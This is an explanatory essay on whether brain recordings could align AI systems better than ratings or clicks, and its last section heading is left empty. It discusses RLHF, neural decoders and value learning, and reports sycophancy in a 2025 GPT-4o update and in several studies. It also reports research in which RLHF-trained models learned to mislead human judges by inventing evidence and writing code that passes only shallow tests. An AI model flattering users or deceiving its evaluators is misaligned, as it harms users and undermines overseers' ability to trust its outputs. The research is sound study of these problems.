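# Would decoded brain signals align AI better than what people say or do?

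## What an alignment signal is, and how one is decoded from the brain

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An alignment signal is any measurement of what people want that developers use to steer a system. Developers now rely mostly on self-report (ratings, instructions and other statements people make about their own judgements and feelings) and on behaviour (what people choose, click on or keep reading). Some researchers propose adding recordings of brain activity, which they hope will reflect what a person thinks more closely than self-report or behaviour does.

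Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the loan repayments in a business plan add up. They don't, because the plan leaves out compound interest, but the chatbot calls the plan impressive and confirms the figures. The user is pleased and clicks thumbs-up. The chatbot's developer now has a wrong answer recorded as a good one, and may use it to train the next version.

The user may have briefly doubted the repayment figure and clicked anyway. If the same user had been wearing a cap of electrodes, the recording might contain a trace of that doubt, which the rating lost. But the user may have felt no doubt, and an apparent trace of it could come from surprise at the praise or a twitch of the jaw. Whether brain data would improve on the thumbs-up depends on which of these cases is most common.

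### How ratings train a system

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains its language models. OpenAI gives a model a prompt, scores its responses against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because people cannot score every response by hand, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores people would give. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

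Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn these picks into scores, developers commonly assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If 75 raters in 100 prefer a flattering answer A to a correcting answer B, the formula puts A's score about 1.1 above B's. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the ideal result of this training, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the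 training favors high scores. The odds of A over B grow by a factor of 3 when β is 1 and by a factor of 9 when β is 2. With β at 2, a model that began at even odds would give the flattering answer 90% of the time, although a quarter of the raters preferred the correcting one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers truly want (say, a correct answer), what raters say, and what the reward model predicts raters would say. The rating is only a proxy for correctness, and the reward model is only a proxy for the rating. Brain data would replace or supplement the rating, but developers would probably still need a reward model. Nobody can wear an electrode cap for millions of training answers, so some model would still have to predict how people's brains would respond.

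### What goes wrong with ratings

The best-known failure happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't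 tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the click data alone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives cleaner evidence that people rate flattery highly. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be wrong, then read an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the community. In the other, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Those answers also left them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, by 28% in the written scenarios and 10% in the live chats. The experiments are a real-life version of the loan example,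 but a Reddit verdict is a much less objective standard than arithmetic, and the participants' own quarrels had no independent verdict.

A careful rater could notice flattery, but Wen and colleagues studied errors that raters miss even when they are trying to find them. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, with a bonus for accuracy. Judges had three minutes per question and ten per program. After the question-answering model was trained on a reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers, judges approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. The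 trained models had learned habits such as inventing supporting evidence and writing code that passed the simple tests a hurried judge would try.

The models were small, the judges had little time, and for the programs the researchers trained with a simulated rater that gave a good score to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Judges with more time would have done better. But after the models were trained, the judges were also more often confident in their mistakes. This matters for the brain proposal because a recording might recover a doubt that a judge felt and didn't mention, but a judge who was convinced had no doubt to recover.

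A 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues found that selecting responses by reward-model score can make output more or less sycophantic, depending on which responses already score higher. The researchers took factual questions and added a hint that the user held a false belief. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers then selected the top-scoring response out of many, the output became more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

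*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people preferred the more agreeable answer in three public datasets of human ratings, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. The preference varied more widely when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site where visitors compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some sycophancy doesn't depend on ratings. When the researchers placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models.

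The two papers are compatible, since training can turn a small lean in the ratings into a large one in the model. But the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests a remedy far cheaper than brain recording, which is to ask different people in a different way. That remedy also has limits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and then checking whether they agree will not expose it. For example, if a long shift makes all the raters careless, their errors may lean in the same direction. A brain recording might show the carelessness, but it would still come from a careless rater.

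### What goes wrong with clicks

Behaviour is useful because we can observe it without asking people anything. Economists have long tended to trust what people do over what they say, and social media companies have built their ranking systems on the same idea. When a user replies to a post or lingers on it, the system counts this as a sign that the user wants more posts like it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked this on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Users liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations,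 but liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked posts also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Engagement therefore conflicted with what users said they wanted for political posts, but hardly did for all posts taken together.

It also leaves open which signal was better. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and partisan hostility went down. Most of the drop came from removing posts by the other political side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side barely changed. We can't tell from the data whether this reflects what users want on reflection or another bias.

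A later study of X suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted conflicted with them somewhat (−0.15). Likes and reposts fitted people's values. Replies fitted them poorly, and for Democrats conflicted with them slightly, presumably because people reply to things that annoy them. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply may lead the algorithm to show more of what provoked it. Epstein and colleagues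 have not tested this causally, their engagement data came from only 149 people, and in their replication the mismatch disappeared for Republicans. Even so, a system that counts an angry reply as the same sort of approval as a like will misjudge what the person values.

### How to build a neural decoder

A neural decoder is a statistical model that estimates a mental state or an intended action from recorded brain activity. It finds patterns that accompanied known states or actions in past recordings and looks for the same patterns in new ones. Today's decoders are much more limited than the brain interface that Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has described as a digital "tertiary layer" on top of the brain's emotional and reasoning systems. People often raise the question of brain data and alignment in the context of that idea.

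In a recent example, Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried to tell from brain activity alone whether a person was satisfied with an AI-generated image (*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, 2026). They intended the method for people who cannot easily speak or type, for instance because of the motor neurone disease ALS, but tested it on ten healthy young adults.

First, each volunteer looked at 130 images, shown with the text prompts used to generate them, while 64 electrodes on the scalp sampled the brain's electrical activity 1,000 times a second. This recording method is called electroencephalography (EEG).

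Raw EEG needs cleaning because blinks and muscle movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does. Researchers filter out what they can and keep only the part of the recording they want to study. Zhang and colleagues kept a two-second window that ended 0.3 seconds before the volunteer pressed a button, so that the decoder could not succeed just by detecting the finger movement.

Those two seconds still amount to 128,000 numbers per image. The next step, feature extraction, reduces them to a few numbers that might matter, such as the strength of a certain rhythm at a certain electrode. Researchers choose the features by hand for some decoders, while other decoders are neural networks that learn features from the data.

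Each recording also needs a label, the answer the decoder should learn to reproduce. Here the label was the button the volunteer pressed, "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". The volunteers rated every image twice, and the researchers threw out the trials where the two ratings differed.

Researchers fit the decoder by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising noise, so researchers then test it on held-out data, which are recordings not used in the fitting. Recordings from one person in one session resemble each other, so a decoder that does well on held-out trials from someone whose other trials were used in the fitting may do far worse on a new person.

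The best decoder, a network first trained on large collections of other people's EEG, was 80.68% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. A much simpler classifier with hand-picked features reached 77.85%. Zhang and colleagues then connected the decoder to an image generator. If the decoder estimated the chance of satisfaction at below 50%, the system rewrote the prompt and generated another image.

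This result is real and could be useful for someone who cannot press a button. But the decoder learned to predict which button the volunteer would press, so even a perfect version would give exactly the same information as a rating. If such a decoder were trained on the user with the business plan, its correct output would be "Satisfied", since that is what the user clicked. Dropping the inconsistent ratings was sensible for the study's purpose, but it makes the decoder less useful for alignment because it removes the trials on which volunteers were unsure. Their hidden doubt is the information a brain signal would need to add to ratings.

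A decoder will depend on ratings unless its labels come from somewhere else. A researcher could plant errors in half of the chatbot's answers, label each recording by whether the answer was wrong, and test whether the decoder detects errors in answers that users rated as fine.

The recording method limits what any decoder can find. EEG has three main alternatives. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the skull and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen with a magnetic scanner. Implanted electrodes sit on or in the brain.

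| Method | What it measures | Delay | Coverage | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp from large groups of neurons active together | Milliseconds | Most of the brain's outer surface, blurred over centimetres; very little from deep structures | A cap, often with gel; blinks and movement spoil the signal |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the surface | Several seconds, because blood flow lags behind neural activity | The outermost centimetre or two of brain under the sensors | A portable cap; hair gets in the way |
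| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | About a second per image, plus the same lag of several seconds | The whole brain, to within a few millimetres or better | Lying still in a large, loud, expensive scanner |
| Implanted electrodes | Firing of single neurons, or voltage from small groups | Milliseconds | Only the tissue close to the electrodes | Brain surgery, with risks to the tissue and a device that ages |

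None of the four methods combines speed, full coverage and comfort. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, puts fMRI's resolution at about 1 millimetre and 1 second, which is orders of magnitude too coarse to pick out single neurons. The participants saw promise in methods that measure the whole brain coarsely. They considered penetrating electrodes unsuitable for whole-brain recording because they damage too many cells for each one they record.

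### Intention, reaction and valuation

Proposals to align AI using brain data differ in what they would decode, and evidence for one does not support the others.

An intention is what a person is about to do or is trying to make happen. Decoders of intention let paralysed people move a cursor or spell out words. The person usually cooperates and can say at once if the cursor went the wrong way, so the researcher has a good way to check the decoder. In the loan example, the intention is to click the thumbs-up, and the company would learn nothing more from decoding it than from the click itself.

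An emotional reaction, such as pleasure or irritation, is a response to something that has just happened. This category also includes the error-related potential, a brief EEG response that follows an event the person perceives as a mistake. A device that picks up such reactions in the background, without the person trying to send a signal, is called a passive brain-computer interface. The user's brief doubt and their pleasure at being called impressive are both reactions of this kind. Both may follow the same sentence, and a decoder that outputs "positive" may have detected only the pleasure.

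Valuation concerns how much an option is worth to someone. Some brain activity rises and falls with the amount a person would pay for a snack, or with the choice they go on to make between two snacks. Of the three, valuation sounds closest to what alignment needs, but it is hard to record outside a laboratory because some of the regions involved lie deep in the brain or on its underside, where EEG and fNIRS pick up little. The value a person places on an option in the moment may also differ from the value they would endorse after learning the facts. For example, the chatbot user may value the flattering answer very highly at first, but not once the first repayment is due.

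The 2023 workshop's summary describes two versions of a brain-based reward signal. In one, cheap devices measure well-being across the whole population, and developers train AI systems to raise it. In the other, an AI system presents people with hypothetical actions and learns from their responses as they occur. Both depend on decoding reactions or valuations rather than intentions. Decoders of intention have been in practical use longer, but their success is little evidence of whether either plan would work.

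### What would settle the question

When a decoder and a rating disagree, deciding which was right requires an outside criterion, a measure independent of both. For the loan, the criterion is arithmetic. Wen and colleagues used answers that people had checked without a time limit, and thorough tests for the programs. For matters of taste or value, the best criterion may be what the person concludes later, with more information and time to think. That conclusion is also a self-report, but it can still be used as long as it comes from a different occasion than the rating under test.

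A study can directly test whether brain signals are better only if it records both the brain signal and the report or choice for the same judgements, and has an outside criterion to compare them with. Agreement between a decoder and a rating is not evidence that the decoder is better. If a decoder and a user's ratings agree on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no judgements, they are right or wrong together on those 80, so the decoder is more accurate overall only if it is right on more than 10 of the remaining 20. A decoder that is no more accurate than the ratings could still be useful if its disagreements helped to identify ratings worth checking.

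The strongest test would also train a system to optimise for each signal, because a proxy that works well on ordinary answers can become less accurate once a system is trained to score highly on it (a Goodhart effect). This happened to the ratings in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Judges misjudged 40.8% of the question-answering model's answers before it was trained on a reward model built from public votes, and 48.2% afterwards. A fair trial of brain data would train one system on ratings and another on decoded responses, with the same amount of optimisation, and then check both against the outside criterion.

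## Theoretical arguments: what brain data could add and what it cannot

Everything a person says or does starts in their brain, but most of what happens there never shows in their words or actions. Nearly everyone who wants to use brain data to align AI argues from this fact. They disagree about which hidden part is worth recovering: feelings the person didn't report, the reasons behind a rating, or the person's values.

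### The case for reading the brain

Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, set out an early version of the case for brain data in 2021, crediting most of the ideas to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Someone answering questions at a computer for half an hour would produce far more data while wearing a brain interface. Long thought the data might also be better, since a model trained on it might learn to reproduce how people think about a sentence as well as the sentence itself.

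Long suggested two relevant uses for brain data. The first is a richer approval signal, which would replace a bare yes or no with information about how the person felt. The second is in value learning, which tries to infer a person's values from evidence. Many sets of values could explain the same behaviour, and neural data might rule some of them out. Long thought this could help even if nobody ever finds a place in the brain where values can be read directly. He called the proposals very sketchy and left open whether decoded feelings would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.

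Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, answered that an interface could read many reactions at once. Most people can rate an answer 6 out of 10, but very few could also rate, separately and on the spot, how much it made them cringe, laugh, recoil or lean in. But he acknowledged that several of the brain regions involved lie deep in the brain, so measuring skin conductance or small facial movements might work better. He had no opinion on whether fifteen rating scales would help alignment more than one.

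Milan Cvitkovic, who writes about neurotechnology, argues for a different use of brain data, which is to help researchers inspect AI systems. To find out whether a model is deceiving someone, researchers need a definition of deception, and he thinks the best way to test a definition of a mental operation is to try it on humans. But a model might mislead people by some process with no human counterpart, so it may be safer to define deception by its effects. Either way, his argument doesn't depend on brain data being a good alignment signal.

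Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology who coined the term passive brain-computer interface, makes the boldest claim. He believes that these devices may offer the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem, according to the notes for Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*. *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, from Zander Labs, the company he co-founded, explains the reasoning. Raters would not have to press anything, and their feedback would arrive continuously, so developers could link it to single words and phrases. The feedback would include raters' reactions while they form a judgment as well as the judgment itself, and it could combine several mental states, such as surprise and mental effort.

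In the loan example, a thumbs-up covers the chatbot's whole answer. If the user's brain produced an error response just after the sentence about repayments, a decoder might identify that sentence as wrong. This is an advantage over a single click, though a developer could also ask raters to highlight doubtful sentences.

Zander Labs sells this technology, and the early evidence from Zander's group is mixed. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), researchers from his university and company recorded EEG from 13 students who read statements one word at a time. Classifiers distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy, and factual errors from correct facts with 66%, where chance was 50%. They could not detect whether a reader agreed with a moral statement, though the students had reported this by pressing a button. An AI system trained on the EEG signal would learn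 that a sentence had provoked a reaction, but not whether to write more like it.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most detailed proposal for using such signals in training. Maël Donoso, who runs the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, calls it reinforcement learning from human brain. To the reward model's score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x, Donoso adds a second term:

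score(x, y) = r(x, y) + α b(x, y)

Here b is a number derived from activity in brain regions linked to valuation, and α sets its weight. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model still applies. Donoso expects that developers would usually need another learned model to predict b.

Suppose the reward model scores the flattering answer 1.1 points above the correcting one, as it would if 75 in 100 raters preferred the flattery. With α at 1, the brain term must be more than 1.1 points higher for the correction to reverse the order. If the praise pleased the raters, the brain term may well be higher for the flattery too, which would widen the gap.

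Donoso also suggests weighting each rating by decoded confidence, so that a thumbs-up from someone who was unsure would count for less than one from someone who was sure. This would demand much less of the decoder than measuring what people value, because it would only have to separate unsure ratings from confident ones. His paper is theoretical, and he says it doesn't try to show that any of these methods work.

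### More information in the brain, but not always in the recording

The idea that the brain must hold more than behaviour does has an exact form. Let V be what a person values, B everything that happens in their brain, and A what they say and do. The mutual information I(V;B) is the amount by which knowing B would reduce our uncertainty about V. We measure it in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If V affects A only through B, then

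I(V;B) ≥ I(V;A)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. All the information A carries about V must come through B, just as the third player in a game of whispers can't know more about the original message than the second player heard.

But no one can observe B. Researchers have only a recording, which Donoso writes as B\*. He hopes that B\* will contain parts of B that are missing from A. The inequality gives no support for this, because the recording is downstream of the brain too:

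I(V;B) ≥ I(V;B\*)

Speech and recordings both lose information on the way out of the brain, and nothing in the mathematics tells us which loses more.

Often the recording will lose more. Suppose the chatbot user wants one of eight kinds of help, all equally likely. A short sentence that names the right one provides 3 bits. Now take a decoder that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, about as often as Zhang and colleagues' did. If its errors fall evenly on both answers, it provides

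1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

per question. We would need at least eleven such decoded answers, with independent errors, to match one sentence.

Brain recordings contain a lot of data, but most of the variation in raw EEG has nothing to do with whether someone is satisfied. Hubinger suggested to Long that someone should estimate how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a brain interface compared with typing. For alignment, the estimate would have to count only information about what the person wants.

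Much of what people value is stored in the connections between their neurons, and only a little of it is active at any moment. A short recording of brain activity can therefore miss values that the person could express in a sentence. If the user types "I promised my sister I would never borrow money again", the chatbot learns about a commitment that may have left no trace in the user's brain activity during the two seconds after the chatbot praised the plan. The inequality still holds, but only if B includes all the brain activity that went into remembering the promise and writing the sentence.

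So far this compares a recording with a report, as if developers had to choose. Donoso wants to use both, and for that the relevant equation is

I(V; A, B\*) = I(V;A) + I(V; B\* | A)

The last term is the information the recording adds about V once we know what the person said and did. It can't be negative, so a report and a recording together contain at least as much information about V as the report alone. This is the best argument for collecting brain data, but the data help only if they contain information about V that the person's words and actions don't. For example, if the user felt a doubt and clicked anyway, a trace of that doubt in the recording would make the last term positive. A decoder that perfectly predicts the click adds nothing to the term, because we already know the user clicked.

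Even if the term is positive, the AI system may not improve. With few volunteers and thousands of measurements from each, a reward model can fit chance patterns in the recordings and become less accurate than it would be without brain data. Donoso acknowledges this risk and thinks we can't determine from existing results how large it would be or how much data would be enough.

### A decoder inherits the bias in its labels

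Suppose the recording does contain everything we need. If the decoder's labels are ratings, we can work out exactly what it will learn.

Let L be the rating, and let f be the decoder, which turns a recording B\* into an estimate. Researchers commonly fit f by making the average squared error, E[(L − f(B\*))²], as small as possible. Consider all the moments when the recording looks the same, B\* = b. The decoder has to give the same output c at all of them, and its average squared error there is

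E[(L − c)² | B\* = b] = Var(L | B\* = b) + (E[L | B\* = b] − c)²

The first part is the spread of the ratings, which doesn't depend on c. The second part is zero when c equals the average rating at those moments. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the decoder converges on E[L | B\*], the average rating people give when their brain activity looks like this.

Now suppose each rating is made up of what the person really thinks, a bias and some noise:

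L = V + bias + noise

Then the decoder converges on

E[V | B\*] + E[bias | B\*] + E[noise | B\*]

If the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the recording, the last term disappears. The bias term does not.

Say the user would privately give the loan answer 4 out of 10, but flattery makes people add 2 points. Noise shifts each rating by up to a point either way, so users in this position give it 5, 6 or 7, averaging 6. A decoder trained on their ratings will output about 6. More volunteers or a better scanner will bring its output closer to 6.

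A better scanner can do harm. Suppose a decoder is trained to predict people's ratings, half the answers in its training data are flattering, and flattery raises a rating by 2 points. If the brain recordings show what people privately think but not whether they have been flattered, the decoder adds the average bias of 1 point to every score. A flattering answer and an honest answer that are both worth 4 will both get 5. The scores are too high, but the ranking is right, and training depends mostly on the ranking. If the recordings also show the pleasure of being praised, the decoder learns that people in this state rate 2 points higher. It then gives the flattering answer 6 and the honest one 4.

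The noise result is more favorable to brain data. If ratings are noisy but unbiased, the decoder will be more accurate than a single rating when the recording leaves less uncertainty about the person's real opinion, V, than the noise in that rating. Such a decoder could help people who make random mistakes when rating, although developers can also reduce those mistakes by asking for the rating twice. Some mistakes are not random, however. If tired raters give higher scores and the recording shows tiredness, the decoder will learn to give higher scores when raters are tired.

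The solution is to collect labels where people have no reason to distort their answers. Researchers might pay volunteers for accuracy, promise them anonymity, or use statements whose truth is already known, as some experiments have done. They could then use a decoder trained on these labels in situations where people do distort their answers. If the decoder outputs 4 for the loan answer and the user's rating is 6, the difference of 2 is an estimate of the bias in the rating.

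This works only if the same brain activity means the same thing in both situations, which may not hold for flattery. Suppose the decoder learned from neutral answers that each unit of a pleasure-related response is worth one point. The loan answer produces 4 units on its merits and 2 more because it calls the user impressive. The decoder outputs 6 again, even though every label it learned from was honest. To prevent this error, the training data would have to include honestly labeled examples of flattering answers, so that the decoder could learn to separate the two sources of pleasure.

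Developers who can get honest ratings may not need a decoder, because they could train an ordinary reward model directly on those ratings. Brain recording is useful only where honest answers are impossible to get and a decoder trained elsewhere still works.

### Misreporting, ignorance and reactions people would disown

So far V has stood for "what the person really thinks", but a rating can match that perfectly and still be wrong. The user who approved the bad loan plan may have made one of three different errors.

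The user may have doubted the repayment figure and clicked thumbs-up anyway, out of politeness or haste. This is misreporting, because the user had the right information in their head but didn't report it. A neural decoder could in principle recover it.

They may never have heard of compound interest. In that case they believed the figures were right and said so, and a perfect decoder would find the same belief. Training a model can make such errors more common, as it seems to have done among Wen and colleagues' judges. Decoded confidence would help with people who sense that they don't know enough to judge, but an "I don't know" button on the form would also let them report this. People who feel sure and are wrong need someone to show them the calculation.

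Or the user may have loved the praise and given the thumbs-up as thanks, but would be embarrassed to learn that an AI system was now flattering them because of it. In this case the rating was sincere and the user knew how they had reacted, but they wouldn't want that reaction to count. Whether people endorse a reaction on reflection depends on a later judgement that they may not have made yet, so a recording of the reaction can't contain the answer.

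Donoso argues that because some valuation happens automatically, brain data has "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack. This would help with misreporting, since a person can't easily fake a response they don't control. But automatic responses are also a likely source of reactions people would disown. A flattering sentence appeals immediately, and discounting it takes time and effort. Donoso lists self-control among the things researchers might decode. A sign that someone was resisting an impulse would be useful, but it would not show whether they were right to resist.

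Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) face a similar problem on a larger scale in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which surveys ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including fine-tuning models on brain data and working out the brain's reward functions. Human brains also produce wars, prejudice and favouritism, so the paper recommends copying only the beneficial features. This is sensible, but the brain doesn't show which of its features are beneficial, so whoever selects them needs a standard from somewhere else.

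### Goals and flaws look alike from outside

Some researchers hope that a complete understanding of the brain could supply that standard. Beren (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, points out that human values exist and guide real people's actions, so some mechanism must make this happen. If we understood that mechanism, we might be able to build it into AI systems. The forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* goes further. Its author wants researchers to decode human values, or whatever generates them, "directly from the source", and claims that this would make alignment with human values a technical problem with little need for philosophy.

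The main obstacle is a result that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published in 2018. They asked whether an observer who knew everything a person would ever do, in every possible situation, could work out what the person wanted. They called this complete list of behaviour a policy, π. To explain it, the observer needs a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns goals into actions, including any mistakes they make along the way. An explanation fits if

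p(R) = π

Too many explanations fit the same behaviour. Take a user who always clicks thumbs-up on flattering answers. They might want flattery and be good at getting it, or want the truth and be bad at recognising it. They might also hate flattery but always do the opposite of what would serve them, or want nothing and click by reflex. All four explanations predict the same clicks, including every future click, so we could never tell them apart by collecting more behavioural data.

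Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not solve this either. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can calculate π from it, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But some absurd explanations are barely more complicated than π. One is that the person is perfectly rational and their only goal is to do exactly what they do. The sensible explanation, which combines real goals with particular human weaknesses, probably takes longer to write down, so a preference for simplicity will tend to favour the absurd ones.

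They concluded that an observer needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what should count as the person's real preference. Observations can't supply this premise. One example is "People usually mean what they say when they are calm and well informed."

Brain data helps up to a point. If the user's brain shows an error response to the false repayment figure, followed by activity that suppresses it, then "wants the truth but gave in" becomes more believable than "clicks by reflex". Long's hope that neural data would narrow the set of possible values is reasonable in this sense. We also have good reason to favour explanations that match how the brain works, and a user who perfectly pursues the opposite of their goals doesn't match anything neuroscientists know.

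But even if we extend π to include every event in the brain as well as every action, we can still divide it into goals and flaws in many ways. Suppose neuroscientists trace a circuit that makes people favour whoever praises them. They could learn when it fires, which genes build it and how strongly it affects a rating. But they couldn't determine from more measurements of the circuit whether it is a bias that distorts the user's judgement of the loan plan or an expression of a real wish for kindness. To decide, we'd probably look at whether users still approve of the circuit's influence after someone has explained it to them. That is a good test, but to use it we have to assume that the later, better-informed judgement should overrule the earlier one.

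The replies to *Neuroscience and Alignment* make much the same objection. One commenter argued that we must decide what we mean by values before looking for them in the brain, and that calling the work technical doesn't avoid this question. Another compared moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole. On this view, our brains match our values in the circumstances that shaped both, but the same mechanism in a much larger brain might not. The author answered that finding out what determines a person's values may be hard but is still a technical job. That is true, but deciding which of those causes to keep is not a technical job.

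Even so, the assumptions needed may be modest. Hardly anyone would dispute that the user's opinion of the loan plan counts for more after they have seen the correct repayments. Given a premise like that, neuroscience could help a lot, for example by finding signals that predict which ratings people will later take back. Researchers can test such predictions without a complete theory of human values.

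### Is there a single value in the brain to read?

Donoso's extra term b is one number, which makes sense only if the brain activity it comes from measures something like overall value. Neuroscientists disagree about whether any brain activity does this.

The case that it does rests largely on work by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, who reported in 2006 on monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. They calculated from the choices how much of one juice a monkey would trade for the other. They also found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, whose firing followed the value of the juice on offer or the juice chosen. Some of these neurons responded the same way to a small amount of a favourite juice and a larger amount of a less favoured one, when the monkey treated them as equal. The firing didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared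 on, or which way the monkey had to look to choose it. Brain scans of people later gave similar results for a neighbouring region. Donoso cites work in which activity there followed the value of different kinds of goods, as if the brain converted them into a common currency.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this reading in 2021. They accepted that the firing of many neurons correlates with value but denied that this shows the brain computes values and uses them to choose. An animal can learn directly which action to take in which situation, without scoring the options on a common scale. People often decide by rules of thumb that don't require such scores either, such as picking the brand they know. The firing of neurons involved in these choices could still correlate with value, because whatever makes an option valuable also makes it attract attention or prompt an action. On this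 view, value is a convenient summary that researchers calculate from choices and then find to be correlated with brain activity.

If Padoa-Schioppa and Assad are right, a decoder has something definite to measure, at least for choices like those between juices. Wanting a chatbot to correct one's arithmetic is very different from preferring one juice to another, but a common currency would give some reason to expect the same signal to cover both. If Hayden and Niv are right, a decoder trained on snack choices has learned only what accompanies those choices, and we have no particular reason to trust it on anything else. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav leans towards the second view and doubts that the brain separates its ultimate goals from its habits and means in any form that an AI system could use.

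Some proposals don't depend on the outcome. A decoder that flags doubtful ratings can use any pattern that works, whatever it represents. Byrnes's idea of reading many reactions separately may even suit a brain with no common currency. But if the brain doesn't combine the reactions, developers will have to decide how much amusement makes up for how much disgust, and the weights they choose will be a judgement about what people should want from the system.

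### Is a brain interface just a faster keyboard?

The blogger niplav collected arguments on both sides and came away with one main objection. Almost anything a person could do for an AI system through a brain interface, such as give feedback or check its reasoning, they could also do by typing, only more slowly. If the interface doubles the speed at which people can supervise AI, that advantage disappears once AI becomes twice as fast or twice as capable, and AI keeps improving. Speeding up interaction also helps little if we don't already know a kind of interaction that makes AI systems safe. niplav also noted that developers could use the same interfaces to build more capable AI, so safety work would not necessarily catch up.

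However, niplav conceded that enough extra interaction could make a qualitative difference, and reported rating brain-interface research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, while stressing that the number was rough. The objection applies not only to alignment signals but also to plans to "merge" people with AI or make them more intelligent.

niplav's argument works well against part of Zander Labs' case. If the benefit is that raters no longer need to press buttons, developers can get the same speed by hiring more raters. The best reply starts from a proposition Donoso takes from Mineault and colleagues, that brain data is worth having either when it becomes cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour can't provide the information at all. niplav's factor of two applies only to the first case, because in the second, faster typing wouldn't supply the missing information.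 For example, a user who briefly doubts an answer but forgets the doubt before reaching the end won't report it however much they write, so the term I(V; B\* | A) stays above zero.

Whether such cases are common enough to matter is an empirical question. The reply also covers only misreporting. As AI systems take on more work that people can't check unaided, more of the errors will come from ignorance. For those errors, niplav if anything understates the problem, because the interface would not provide even a constant advantage.

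## Studies that test brain signals against reports and choices

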